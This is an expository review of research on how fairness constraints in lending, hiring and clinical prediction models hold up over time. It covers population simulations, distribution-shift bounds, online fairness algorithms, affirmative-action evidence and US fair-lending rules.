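In Eutopia, people apply less when their group is poorer. *Long-term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, a workshop paper by Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues, instead simulates people leaving for good when they think the lender has treated them unfairly. Each applicant can see the results of ten others, eight from their own group and two from the other. Refused applicants who could have repaid leave if the lender also refused them in the previous round or if they see their own group refused at a higher rate. All refused applicants who would have defaulted also leave.

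The lender tries to predict repayment accurately, with or without a fairness constraint. One constraint, long-term counterfactual fairness, requires that a person would have the same chance of approval at a chosen future date if they belonged to the other group. The results after five rounds were as follows.

| Constraint | Applicants remaining | Difference between groups, in points | Measured long-term unfairness |
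|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | 14.0 | 0.244 |
| Equal opportunity | 22.4% | 3.6 | 0.329 |
| Demographic parity | 18.0% | 2.8 | 0.610 |
| Long-term counterfactual fairness | 24.2% | 1.6 | 0.053 |

The two groups were about the same size, so the first row implies that only about 8% of the disadvantaged group remained, compared with 22% of the other group. These departures made the lender look fairer both with no constraint and under equal opportunity. In both cases, measured unfairness was higher when Dankloff and colleagues reran the simulation and kept everyone in the pool. They call this survivorship bias, because the measure covers only those who are left. Under demographic parity, however, departures made measured unfairness higher from the fourth round on.

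Compared with no constraint, both per-step constraints kept more people in the pool and kept the groups' departure rates closer together, but both ended with higher measured unfairness. Based on these figures, a lender that cared mainly about participation could reasonably choose equal opportunity, but one that cared about where the groups ended up would not.

Some of the results follow from how the simulation works. Whatever the lender does, the features that represent creditworthiness improve by 1.0 every round for the unprotected group but by only 0.2 for the disadvantaged group. This external drift alone separates the groups by 3.2 over four updates.

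The rule for leaving is also very sensitive to chance. If the lender refused 30% of applicants in both groups, about half of those refused would still see their own group doing worse when they had only two neighbours from the other group for comparison. That helps explain why at least three quarters of applicants had left by the fifth round under every policy. Dankloff and colleagues plan to test other network sizes and mixtures, and to use real data.

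### Does profit maximisation cause harm?

Profit maximisation left a smaller credit gap than equal opportunity in ML-fairness-gym, but one of the larger wealth gaps in Eutopia, where Palit and colleagues conclude that it is as harmful as equal opportunity. The two lending models differ in several ways that could explain the different results.

| | Srinivasan | Palit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
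| Effect of a default on the borrower | Lowers credit score | None |
| Who applies | Fixed pool | More people from the richer group |
| Profit-maximising lender considers | Immediate profit | Profit over time |
| Measure of inequality | Credit scores | Wealth |

Whether a lender's caution protects borrowers depends most on how a default affects them. In ML-fairness-gym, a cautious lender spares risky applicants a likely fall in their scores. In Eutopia, every loan helps the borrower on average. Even the riskiest applicant, who has a 25% chance of default, has an expected gain of about $3,800 from a $30,000 loan. The lender expects to lose $3,450 on that loan, so it refuses, which leaves the applicant worse off on average.

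That explains why refusals hurt people in Eutopia, but not why they hurt women more, since the two groups are equally risky. Refusals hurt women more because of the second difference, which is how often men and women apply. If both groups applied equally often, an even-handed lender would add about the same amount to each group's wealth, and the wealth gap would stay near its starting point.

The two experiments also disagree less than they seem to. In Srinivasan's ML-fairness-gym experiment, profit maximisation leaves a smaller gap than equal opportunity. In Eutopia the two policies roughly tie, and profit maximisation looks harmful mainly in comparison with a policy that targets wealth directly, which Srinivasan did not test. Neither experiment suggests that lenders can achieve long-run equality by maximising profit alone. To find out which assumption explains the difference in results,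 someone would have to change the assumptions one at a time in a single simulator, for example by making defaults costly in Eutopia while keeping its rule for applications.

### From a possible mechanism to a common one

The Eutopia simulation shows that equal true positive rates do not guarantee equal wealth. Estimating how often such gaps arise would require knowing how strongly real applications depend on wealth, how much a default costs a borrower and how both vary between lenders. None of the three studies measured these. Eutopia uses real income data for its starting population, but everything that happens afterwards depends on assumed rules.

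Running more seeds doesn't test the simulation's assumptions. The spread across ten seeds measures random variation under one set of assumptions, and the results would be just as consistent if those assumptions were wrong. The sizes of the effects are even less reliable than their directions. In the equal-opportunity runs, the average man took out 318 loans and gained more than a million dollars, but the simulation leaves out spending, retirement and death.

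The choice of measure can also favour a particular solution. In Eutopia, the most successful policy was the one that penalised the wealth gap, which was also one of the main measures of success. Dankloff and colleagues took their measure of long-term unfairness from the same earlier work as the constraint that scored best on it. These results usefully show that the policies do what they were designed to do, but comparing them on another measure would be a harder test.

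*Environments*, part of the documentation for ML-fairness-gym, states that good performance in a simulation is in no way sufficient to certify a system for real use. The documentation recommends using simulations to identify patterns that researchers can then look for in the real world. The pattern in Eutopia would be fairly easy to look for, since a lender could check whether one group's share of applications was falling while approval rates stayed equal. The lender would need only its application records, not information about whether refused applicants would have repaid. However, those records would not show whether people had stopped applying because they had moved to a cheaper lender or because they had given up.

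## Real data that drift: fairness fitted to the past

Simulated populations change according to rules a researcher wrote. Real populations also change because of outside events, such as a recession. A lender that set its cut-offs to meet a fairness criterion on last year's applicants can therefore fail the same criterion this year, even if its own loans affected nobody.

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for loans. In each group, 50 people have high scores, and 90% of them would repay. The other 50 have low scores, and 30% of them would repay. The lender approves only people with high scores, so both approval rates are 50%. Of the 60 people in each group who would repay, 45 have high scores, so both true positive rates are 75%. The next year, the lender keeps its cut-off and group $a$ stays the same, but group $b$ changes in one of three ways.

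| Change in group $b$ | Approval rate | True positive rate | Criterion broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift: only 30% have high scores, but people with a given score repay as often as before | 30% | 56% | Both |
| Concept drift: scores stay the same, but only 60% of high scorers would repay | 50% | 67% | Equal opportunity |
| Label shift: only 40% of the group would repay, but scores among qualified and among unqualified people are spread as before | 37.5% | 75% | Demographic parity |

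Covariate shift, a change in who applies, lowers the approval rate. It also lowers the true positive rate, because more of group $b$'s good borrowers now have low scores. Concept drift, a change in how scores relate to outcomes, doesn't affect demographic parity, because the lender still approves the same people, but it changes how many people on each side of the cut-off are qualified. Label shift changes both who applies and how scores relate to outcomes, since fewer people have high scores and those who do repay less often (80% instead of 90%). The true positive rate stays the same under label shift because it depends only on how qualified people's scores are distributed, which label shift leaves unchanged.

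### How far the gap can grow

Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, prove that a fixed rule which satisfies equal opportunity will still satisfy it after any label shift. Demographic parity has no such protection. Write $\alpha_g$ for group $g$'s qualification rate, $\mathrm{TPR}_g$ for its true positive rate and $\mathrm{FPR}_g$ for its false positive rate, the share of unqualified people approved. The approval rate is then

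$$\alpha_g\,\mathrm{TPR}_g+(1-\alpha_g)\,\mathrm{FPR}_g.$$

In the example, the lender approves 75% of qualified people and 12.5% of unqualified people. Each one-point fall in group $b$'s qualification rate lowers its approval rate by 0.625 points, so a 20-point fall opens a 12.5-point gap in approval rates between the groups. Parity lasts only if the two groups' approval rates happen to change by the same amount. If the rule separates qualified from unqualified people equally well in both groups, their qualification rates must also change by the same number of points.

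Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, derive a worst case. If group $g$'s qualification rate moves by at most $B_g$ under label shift, then for two groups

$$\text{new parity gap}\;\le\;\text{old parity gap}+\sum_g B_g\,\big|\mathrm{TPR}_g-\mathrm{FPR}_g\big|.$$

In the example, the bound is $0+0.2\times0.625$, or 12.5 points, which is exactly the gap that appeared. If both groups' rates could move by 20 points, the bound would be 25 points, but the gap would get that large only if one group improved while the other declined. A recession that hit both groups equally would leave no gap, so the bound can be much larger than the actual gap.

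The bound is also larger for more accurate rules. Label shift cannot affect the parity gap of a lender that approves people at random, but if a lender approves exactly the qualified applicants, its approval rates change by as much as the qualification rates do. Chen and colleagues have a separate bound for covariate shift, which allows the most change for groups with approval rates near 50%. Neither bound covers a mixture of the two shifts, and the lender has to supply its own limit on how much the population will change next year.

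Adjusting the cut-offs can restore parity, but sometimes this means approving many people who would not repay. After the label shift in the example, the lender could keep group $a$'s cut-off unchanged and approve another 12.5 people per 100 in group $b$. All of them would have low scores, and only two would repay.

Asiaee and Aryan propose a method that finds the new cut-offs without waiting to see who repays. It estimates each group's new qualification rate from the new applicants' features, corrects the predicted chances of repayment and then equalises approval rates. They tested it on Adult, a standard dataset from a 1994 US census survey, which they resampled to create label shift. In one test, the method reduced the parity gap from 18.9 points to 1.3 but lowered accuracy from 84.6% to 82.1%. In a test on synthetic data, restoring parity raised the gap in error rates from about 3 points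 to 15.

The method depends on diagnosing the shift correctly. In the lending example, a lender that saw group $b$'s approval rate fall to 37.5% could use the formula above to calculate that 40% of the group would now repay. But if covariate shift had cut approvals to 30%, the same formula would give 28%, when 48% would actually repay. With only two score levels, the lender cannot tell from the scores alone which shift has happened.

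### Census data across states and years

In *Retiring Adult* (2021), Ding, Hardt and colleagues built datasets from US census surveys covering all 50 states from 2014 to 2018. In their main task, a model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000, using ten features such as age, education and occupation. A national model with no fairness constraint predicted a high income 17.7 percentage points more often for white people than for Black people. Adjusting the cut-offs reduced this gap to 0.3 points but lowered accuracy from 81.7% to 79.2%.

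When Ding and colleagues trained a model on one state's data and tested it on the other 49, accuracy and the parity gap could each go up or down unpredictably. A model adjusted to satisfy parity in the state it was trained on could violate it in another.

Time had much less effect. A national model fitted to 2014 data became slightly less accurate each year until 2018, but its parity gap hardly changed. Models that Ding and colleagues constrained to satisfy parity on 2014 data still satisfied it on 2018 data. This is good evidence against assuming that a constraint fitted to old data will soon fail.

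Ding and colleagues leave open why fairness was more stable over time than across states. Concept drift may be one reason. Wage growth pushes more people above a fixed $50,000 line every year, while education and occupation change slowly. The model then makes much the same predictions each year, so parity holds, but more of the predictions are wrong. Chen and colleagues found in the same data source that the share of people above the line changed more over time than the features did, which fits this explanation. But concept drift should also disturb equal opportunity, and Ding and colleagues report similar stability for other criteria, so any effect of concept drift was probably small.

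These years also contained no recession, and national figures can hide local changes. When Chen and colleagues applied individual states' 2014 models to 2018 data, the parity gap between men and women could grow while accuracy fell. Their label-shift bound overestimated the change over time, but by less than roughly a factor of ten. When models were moved between states, their parity bound was useful only for some cut-offs.

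Fitting a model to newer data did not shrink the gap between groups. A model with no constraint, fitted to a reconstruction of the 1994 data, had true positive rates of 58.0% for white people and 46.5% for Black people, a gap of 11.5 points. One fitted to the much larger 2018 dataset had rates of 66.5% and 51.7%, a gap of 14.8 points. This comparison is a weak measure of the trend because the two surveys differ and $50,000 was worth far more in 1994. But it does show that a lender cannot rely on fresh data alone to close a gap.

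### Clinical models over ten years

Medical records allow a longer test. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, studied 1,739,666 operations on US veterans. They trained models on 2013 data to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, then checked them every quarter from 2014 to 2023. Because they ran the models on past records, the predictions could not have influenced anyone's treatment, so any drift had causes outside the models.

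In a second version, an automatic monitor tracked calibration, or how well predicted risks matched actual outcomes, across all patients. When calibration worsened, the program recalibrated the model. This happened twice for deaths, six times for readmissions and four times for pneumonia.

Without updates, the accuracy gap between women and men grew for all three outcomes. Updating the models returned the gap to near its original size for readmissions, slowed its growth for deaths and made no difference for pneumonia. The pneumonia model also lost accuracy faster for Black patients than for white patients. Updating improved its accuracy for both groups but did not close the gap that had opened between them.

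Calibration, by contrast, became more equal between men and women under the original pneumonia model, because it worsened for men and stayed stable for women. Recalibration mainly helped men, so in later years the gap was larger with updates than without them. An auditor who looked only at the gap would have preferred the original model, despite its worse calibration for men.

Part of the reason may be that Davis and colleagues' updates adjusted predicted risks in the same way for every patient. Such an adjustment cannot correct an error that affects only women. Since 91% of the patients were men, men's outcomes also largely determined when the updates happened and how they changed the predicted risks.

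Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026), in *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, retrained whole models instead. They used about 11,300 weekly records from 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes to predict which weeks would include repeated episodes of severe high blood sugar. They divided each of four datasets into six batches in chronological order. The table shows the gap in true positive rates and the AUC under three strategies. AUC measures how well a model ranks high-risk weeks above low-risk ones (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

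| Groups compared by | Gap with no retraining | Gap with latest batch only | Gap with all past data | AUC, no retraining and all past data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 21 points | 13 | 16 | 0.61 and 0.65 |
| Age | 16 | 17 | 12 | 0.62 and 0.65 |
| Caregiver's education | 25 | 20 | 17 | 0.59 and 0.64 |
| Household income | 19 | 19 | 17 | 0.60 and 0.64 |

Retraining on all past data improved AUC and narrowed the gap in every row. It also narrowed the gaps in positive predictions. So retraining can improve both accuracy and fairness, although here it left gaps of 12 to 17 points.

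It is less clear that the improvement came from keeping up with drift. A random sample of all earlier patients, about the size of one batch, gave nearly the same AUC as the full data and a higher AUC than the latest batch alone. If recent patients had differed greatly from earlier ones, the latest batch should have given the higher AUC. Each batch also held only about 17 to 30 of a dataset's 99 to 181 patients, so a few patients could change a gap considerably.

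Retraining also has a drawback for individual patients, whose predictions can flip without any change in their condition. This happened to 5.4% of patients from lower-income households and 3.6% of those from higher-income ones.

Neither clinical study imposed a fairness constraint when it updated its models, so both tested ordinary maintenance. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) comes closer. It recalibrates credit scores by group, which reduced the parity gap by an average of 2.6 points without lowering AUC. But the initial racial parity gaps were only about 1 to 3 points, and the recession in the data was simulated. There is therefore still little evidence on what happens when an institution re-imposes a constraint on real, drifting data.

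### Methods that adapt as data arrive

Early methods for drifting data corrected the data before learning from them. *Fairness-enhancing interventions in stream classification* (2019) describes a program that checks each new chunk of data for discrimination, relabels or reweights it if necessary, and updates the classifier. Fair training data do not guarantee fair predictions, so one version starts from scratch whenever its predictions become discriminatory. *Online and Customizable Fairness-aware Learning* (2020) measures parity cumulatively over the whole stream instead of in each chunk.

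Later methods guarantee limits on regret, which is usually defined as the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best single rule for the whole period, chosen in hindsight. Zhao, Mi and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Fairness-Aware Online Meta-Learning for Changing Environments*, point out that low regret of this kind does not imply good performance when the environment changes. If a lender's best cut-off is 600 in one year and 700 in the next, the best single cut-off might be 650. A lender that used 650 throughout would then have no regret, even though its cut-off was wrong in both years.

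Their method, FairSAOML, is therefore designed to keep regret low over shorter stretches as well. It allows violations of the fairness constraint in some rounds but limits their total. An extended version, *Dynamic Environment Responsive Online Meta-Learning with Fairness Awareness* (2024), proves tighter limits on both regret and total violation.

Control methods are used to decide when to intervene in a deployed model. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) uses measures of drift and reliability to choose among doing nothing, recalibrating, retraining, and doing both. It does not model fairness between groups. This matters because, as the surgical data show, a monitor that tracks only overall calibration can leave a gap between groups open or widen it. A controller could intervene based on the gap, but estimates of it would be noisy for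 small groups.

*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) avoids refitting by training a model in advance to handle a range of group proportions, but the designer has to guess the range.

### One algorithm, step by step

Du and colleagues call their algorithm LoTFair. Let $x_t$ be the decision rule in round $t$, $f_t(x)$ the loss that a rule $x$ would cause in that round, and $g_t(x)$ the approval rate of group $a$ minus that of group $b$. The algorithm also keeps two running penalties, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, which start at zero. Each round has three steps:

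1. Choose the new rule using only the previous round's loss and gap:

$$x_t=\arg\min_x\;\nabla f_{t-1}(x_{t-1})^\top(x-x_{t-1})+(\lambda_{1,t}-\lambda_{2,t})\,g_{t-1}(x)+\frac{\|x-x_{t-1}\|^2}{2\alpha}.$$

2. Make the decisions, then observe the loss and the gap.
3. Update the penalties:

$$\lambda_{1,t+1}=\max\big(0,\lambda_{1,t}+\mu\,g_t(x_t)\big),\qquad \lambda_{2,t+1}=\max\big(0,\lambda_{2,t}-\mu\,g_t(x_t)\big).$$

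The first term in the formula for the new rule favours rules that would have lowered the last round's loss. The second favours rules that help whichever group has been behind, and the third discourages large changes. The step size $\alpha$ (not a qualification rate here) controls how fast the rule can move, and $\mu$ controls how fast the penalties grow.

Suppose drift has opened a gap of 10 points in favour of group $a$. Let $x$ be the number of points by which the lender raises group $b$'s approval rate, so the remaining gap is $10-x$, and let the extra loss be $x^2/20$. Take $\alpha=2$ and $\mu=0.1$. In the first round $x=0$ and the gap is 10, so $\lambda_1$ rises to 1. The lender then raises $x$ to 2, which leaves a gap of 8 and raises $\lambda_1$ to 1.8. In the next three rounds the gap is 4.8, 1.3 and −1.8 points. The lender overshoots because the penalty remains after the gap has closed.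 Later gaps in favour of group $b$ partly offset the earlier ones in favour of group $a$.

Du and colleagues prove that if both step sizes shrink in proportion to $T^{-1/3}$, where $T$ is the number of rounds, the total gap satisfies

$$\Big|\sum_{t=1}^T g_t(x_t)\Big|=O\big(T^{2/3}\big).$$

The total can keep growing, but more slowly than the number of rounds. With eight times as many rounds, the limit on the total is four times as large, so the limit on the average gap is halved.

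LoTFair also has a bound on its regret, measured against the best perfectly fair rule for each round. The bound depends on how much the best rule and the gap function change over the whole period. If they change by a constant amount every round, the bound grows faster than the number of rounds, so it guarantees nothing about average loss.

The fairness guarantee requires that the population not change too suddenly. The lender must always be able to move the gap in either direction by more than it can jump between rounds. A pandemic or a financial crisis could break this condition just when drift is worst. The proof also assumes that the loss and the gap are convex functions of the rule, which is not generally true of differences in approval rates.

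Du and colleagues tested LoTFair on the Adult data for 300 rounds, with men and women as the groups. The gap between the groups, summed over rounds, eventually oscillated around 300 percentage points, an average of about one point per round. A per-step constraint that allowed a four-point gap each round would have permitted a total of 1,200. But all the data came from the same 1994 survey, so the test involved no real drift.

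A second test used a week of hourly electricity data from California, in which wind power fell sharply on the fourth day. Under LoTFair, the total gap again grew more slowly than the number of rounds, but the gaps in individual hours were much larger than under the per-step constraint.

A small total gap also doesn't guarantee equal pooled rates. In the earlier example of the blue and red applicants, the gap is zero in both rounds, so LoTFair would have nothing to correct. If the designer chose equal opportunity instead of parity, selective labels would make the gap hard to observe. *Enhancing Group Fairness in Online Settings Using Oblique Decision Forests* (2023) includes a test in which the learner, Aranyani, receives feedback only on people it accepts. It still balanced accuracy and fairness better than the methods it was compared with.

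### Drift that the lender causes

Refitting a rule every round keeps it up to date with the current population but doesn't account for how its decisions change later populations. LoTFair treats each round's loss and gap functions as unaffected by the lender's earlier decisions. Its regret compares the lender with other rules on the same sequence of populations, although those rules might have produced different populations.

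In the earlier example of lasting inequality under equal opportunity, the lender's own decisions moved two equal groups to qualification rates of 57% and 48%. A lender that refitted its rule every month could keep true positive rates equal throughout, but it would treat the growing difference as a fact about the new applicants, just as it would treat a change caused by a recession.

The lender can account for its own influence only if it has a model of how people respond. In *Fairness In a Non-Stationary Environment From an Optimal Control Perspective*, Chen, Li and Zhang model users who leave a service that works badly for them. They choose the service's whole sequence of models at once, aiming for every group's participation to approach 100%. This sequence did better than existing methods in their simulations, but it relied on an approximate model of who would stay or leave.

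## Observations from lending, hiring and affirmative action

A lender needs to know how approvals and refusals affect people afterwards to plan for its own influence. In simulations, researchers assume these effects. They can observe effects of this kind by studying affirmative action, because governments have imposed and lifted such policies on known dates, so researchers can compare people and employers before and after.

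### Employers released from a hiring duty

Executive Order 11246, issued in 1965, required firms with US federal contracts to take active steps against discrimination in hiring. Firms with at least 50 employees and a contract worth $50,000 or more also had to compare the minority share of their workforce with the minority share of qualified people available locally, and set goals and timetables for closing any shortfall. These duties lasted only while the firm held a contract.

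*The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action* (Miller, 2017) studied 36,030 workplaces that came under the affirmative action duty and later left it between 1978 and 2004, as their firms gained and lost contracts. It compared them with workplaces whose firms never held a contract. Before the first contract, the Black share of employees followed the same trend in both groups. Five years after the first contract, the share had risen by about 0.8 percentage points more than in the comparison group. It rose by another 0.8 points in the five years after the last contract.

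In the sample's average workplace of 170 people, 0.8 percentage points is one or two employees. But Miller calculates that a rise of 0.8 to 1.3 points across the whole US workforce would have closed the gap in joblessness between Black and white Americans. Ending the duty did slow the growth, from about 0.32 points a year to about 0.17.

Miller found that former contractors who later won another contract showed no more persistence than those who did not, which is evidence against the idea that employers kept going because they expected to win one. Miller's preferred explanation is that the duty pushed employers to invest in better ways of judging applicants, such as job tests, trained personnel staff and links with schools, which they then kept using. The evidence for this is only suggestive, and Miller cannot rule out that employers changed their beliefs about Black workers, or that Black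 workers preferred workplaces with more Black colleagues.

Miller explains the result by a change in the employer, so it fits neither the leg-up regime nor the lack-of-motivation regime, which both describe how a decision changes applicants' later qualifications. The result also does not test Coate and Loury's worry that a lower bar weakens the incentive to train, because a duty on one employer hardly alters what workers can expect from the whole labour market. It suggests instead that an institution's ability to tell qualified applicants from unqualified ones, which Zhang and colleagues' model holds fixed, can change. If a constraint improves that ability, the benefits can outlast the constraint even when nobody's qualifications change.

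Other researchers have found much smaller effects. Miller cites a 2016 study by Kurtulus, which found that the duty raised the Black share by less than 0.1 points and that the rise disappeared within about four years. Miller responds that such studies compare current contractors with a group that includes former ones. If former contractors keep their gains, the comparison makes the duty look ineffective.

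That answer does not work against *Is Affirmative Action in Employment Still Effective in the 21st Century?* (2022), a US Census Bureau working paper that applied Miller's design to data from 2000 to 2014. It found no effect on hiring or on the employment share of any minority group. Even randomly assigned audits had no effect, which suggests weak enforcement. Both results can be right, since they mostly cover different years, but they make it risky to predict a duty's effect from its wording alone.

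Court-ordered hiring quotas for US police departments were closer to a per-step constraint because they fixed the share of hires. According to Miller, the quotas raised Black employment considerably. After the courts lifted them, the departments kept their gains but made no further progress.

### Applicants who lost a preference

Until 1997 the University of California used different admission cut-offs for different groups. Its Berkeley campus, for example, guaranteed a place to applicants who scored above about 7,150 on an 8,000-point index of grades and test scores. For underrepresented minorities, nearly all of them Black or Hispanic, the cut-off was 6,500. Proposition 209, a ballot measure California voters passed in 1996, ended this practice for students entering from 1998.

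*Affirmative Action, Mismatch, and Economic Mobility after California's Proposition 209* (Bleemer, 2021) links the records of all Californians who applied as first-year students between 1994 and 2002 to their later degrees and wages. It compares the change in minority applicants' outcomes after the ban on affirmative action with the change for white and Asian applicants with similar academic records.

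After the ban, minority applicants became 7.6 percentage points less likely to enrol at the three most selective campuses, and went to less selective universities instead. Among the quarter with the weakest academic records, the share who completed a bachelor's degree fell by 4.3 points. Across all minority applicants, the share with a science or engineering degree fell by 1.0 point and the share with a graduate degree by 1.3. Their average wages between the ages of 24 and 34 fell by 5%. These averages include many people whose choice of university the ban did not affect, so the loss was probably larger for those it did affect.

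This fits the leg-up regime, since the people admitted under the lower cut-off did better afterwards than they would have done elsewhere. It also counts against the mismatch hypothesis, which predicts that the ban would help the applicants whose degree completion fell most. Degree completion fell among both Hispanic and Black applicants, but Hispanic applicants account for the fall in wages, and Bleemer found no evidence of a fall in wages among Black applicants. A model that gives all minority applicants the same transition probabilities would miss this difference.

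The ban also reduced applications to the university, by about 250 a year from Black students and 900 a year from Hispanic students. Almost 80% of these missing applicants would probably have got into at least one campus. Palit's and Dankloff's teams assumed this kind of withdrawal in their simulations, and here it happened among real applicants.

*Affirmative action and university fit* reports an apparently opposite result from the same ban. Graduation rates among the university's minority students rose by 4.35 points, and the study attributes 18% of the rise, or about 0.8 points, to a better match between students and campuses. Bleemer argues that earlier studies of the university's records could not easily separate the effect of the ban from changes in who applied and enrolled. Minority students admitted after 1998 had much higher test scores, so their graduation rate could rise even if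 nobody benefited. Bleemer's study avoids this problem by following applicants to whichever university they attended, so it is stronger evidence of how the ban affected them.

Bleemer's wage records cover only jobs in California's unemployment insurance system, and about 69% of applicants appear in them in a given year. White and Asian applicants are also an imperfect comparison group, because some of them gained places after the ban. Bleemer estimates that their gains could account for at most about 20% of the measured effects. The true figure may be lower, since white and Asian applicants who narrowly missed admission to Berkeley before the ban did about as well at other universities. That estimate is too imprecise to rule out some loss, however.

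### Hiring algorithms that explore

An algorithm trained on past hires learns most about the kinds of people the firm has already interviewed. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) tested a way to address this using 88,666 applications to a large US company for jobs in consulting, finance and data science. The company interviewed about 5% of applicants, and about one in ten interviews led to a hire.

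They compared two algorithms. The ordinary one picks the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. It updates its predictions as results come in, but gives no weight to what it could learn from an interview. The exploring one adds a bonus for uncertainty. Suppose one applicant's predicted chance is 20%, give or take 3 points, and another's is 15%, give or take 10. The ordinary algorithm chooses the first applicant, while the exploring one compares the optimistic figures, 23% and 25%, and chooses the second.

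Li and colleagues also tried the ordinary algorithm with a quota. In each block of 100 applicants, the people it selected had to match the block's racial mix. This makes demographic parity a per-step constraint, with each block as a step.

| Who chooses the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Estimated share hired |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Ordinary algorithm | 4.2% | 32% |
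| Ordinary algorithm with quota | about 19% | about 10% |
| Exploring algorithm | 24.3% | 27% |

The exploring algorithm chose more Black and Hispanic applicants than the quota did, with a much smaller loss of hires and no target for any group. It did use race as an input. When Li and colleagues removed race, ethnicity and gender from the data, the Black and Hispanic share fell to 14%, still above the recruiters' figure.

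They blame the quota's poor result on timing. With about five interviews per 100 applicants, the quota required roughly one Black or Hispanic interviewee in each block, whether that block contained several strong candidates or none. The exploring algorithm could vary the number from block to block. Timing is probably only part of the explanation. Even if the firm had hired none of the Black and Hispanic interviewees and still hired 32% of the rest, the overall rate would have been 26%. The quota also fixed the white and Asian shares in every block, which may account for some of the remaining drop.

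The hiring rates are estimates because of selective labels. For applicants the firm never interviewed, Li and colleagues relied on the results of similar applicants it did interview. This would mislead if recruiters had picked people for good qualities that the data do not record. To check, the researchers used the firm's random assignment of applicants to recruiters. If recruiters had been selecting for such qualities, the strictest ones should have chosen the best interviewees, but they did not.

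The firm never used either algorithm. The test replays old applications over less than a year and a half, and neither algorithm visibly learned anything in that time. Li and colleagues had to simulate changes in applicant quality to show that exploring helps an algorithm adapt to them. The study is good evidence that a myopic algorithm can shut out groups it has little data on, but it does not measure how an interview affects an applicant's later career.

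### What remains unknown about loans

None of these studies follows a population under an algorithm that must meet a fairness constraint at every step. The hiring quota comes closest, but it was imposed on past records, so it could not affect who applied next. Miller and Bleemer observed real people, but human decision-makers, not algorithms, carried out the duties and preferences they studied.

Bleemer's results also concern jobs and degrees rather than loans. A loan can leave a borrower worse off than a refusal, because a borrower who defaults still owes the money and has a damaged credit record. Failing a course has neither consequence. The results are therefore weak grounds for assuming that lending falls in the leg-up regime.

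A bank could measure the effect of loans directly by adapting the check that Li and colleagues ran on recruiters. Suppose it assigns applicants at random to lenient loan officers, who approve 60%, and strict ones, who approve 50%. Two years later, 46% of the lenient officers' applicants and 45% of the strict officers' are creditworthy, counting those refused as well as those approved. The 10 extra approvals per 100 applicants produced one more creditworthy person, so each extra approval raised the expected number of creditworthy people by 0.1.

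This gives the effect of one extra approval without separate estimates of the four transition probabilities. But the bank would need later credit records for the people it refused, and separate estimates for each group. The result would apply only to applicants on whom strict and lenient officers disagree. A constraint that moved the cut-off much further would affect people the comparison doesn't cover.

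### How lenders test for fairness

US lenders have had to avoid discrimination in credit for about 50 years, and many have teams that test their models for it. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists about what these teams do.

A team usually starts testing a new model by checking its inputs and removing protected characteristics such as race, along with anything that closely stands in for them. The team then checks the results of the models that pose the greatest risk, such as those used for approvals or pricing. One common measure is the adverse impact ratio, which divides one group's approval rate by another's. If a lender approves 40% of Black applicants and 50% of white applicants, the ratio is 0.8. This ratio measures demographic parity on one set of data.

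Outside mortgages, lenders generally do not hold data on race, so they estimate it from surnames and addresses. Most of the testing covers only race and sex, which one engineer said was because regulators were satisfied with that.

If a model fails the check, many teams look for an alternative that performs about as well with a smaller gap. They usually drop one input at a time and retrain. A few lenders generate thousands of candidate models and choose the fairest among those within 1% or 2% of the best performance. Others accept no loss of performance. Some interviewees found this refusal hard to defend, because the same firms may let a model's performance drift down by 2.5% or 5% before they retrain it.

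Black and colleagues asked regulators how often firms run these tests but report no typical interval. They also describe no lender that tracked how its borrowers, or the people it refused, fared afterward. They did not interview smaller lenders or state regulators, and people may describe their own compliance work too favorably. Even so, the tests interviewees described would not detect a group falling behind over many rounds.

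One firm's method could hide such a problem. It compares the default rates that a model predicts for each group with the group's past rates, and treats the model as low-risk if it does not widen the difference between groups. If the lender's own earlier decisions had lowered one group's repayment rate, the historical figures would already include that damage, and the method would treat a model that reproduced it as low-risk.

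The interviewees mostly credited regulators' inspections for the work that gets done. One lawyer told Black and colleagues that without the legal risk, "we wouldn't even do this review". What lenders check over time therefore depends heavily on what the law and regulators require.

### What US law allows

US fair-lending law has recognised two kinds of discrimination, which *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (Kumar, Hines and Dickerson, 2022) explains for computer scientists. Disparate treatment means treating people differently on a prohibited basis, such as race or sex. Disparate impact means applying a rule that looks neutral but disproportionately harms a protected group. In a disparate-impact case, the claimant identifies the rule and its effect, and the lender can reply that the rule meets a legitimate business need. The claimant can still win by showing that the lender refused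 a less discriminatory alternative.

Separate cut-offs for Black and white applicants would be the plainest form of disparate treatment. This is a serious obstacle for per-step constraints, which generally need such cut-offs. Lenders tend to go further and build their models without any data on race. Black and colleagues think this reading of the law is too strict, but it has led many firms to avoid the more effective methods in the fairness literature.

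Special purpose credit programmes, which serve groups that would otherwise struggle to get loans, are an exception. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the main federal regulator of consumer lending, narrowed this exception. Under the new rule, a programme run by a for-profit lender may select people by religion, marital status, age or receipt of public assistance, but not by race or sex, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026). The rule did not change the requirements for programmes run by governments and non-profits.

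The same rule, the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), also removes disparate impact from the regulation that implements the Act, effective 21 July 2026. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections Regulation B* traces the deleted wording to 1977. The change follows a presidential order of April 2025 that told agencies to stop relying on disparate impact. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) notes that by the time of the rule, the bureau's examiners were already looking only for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

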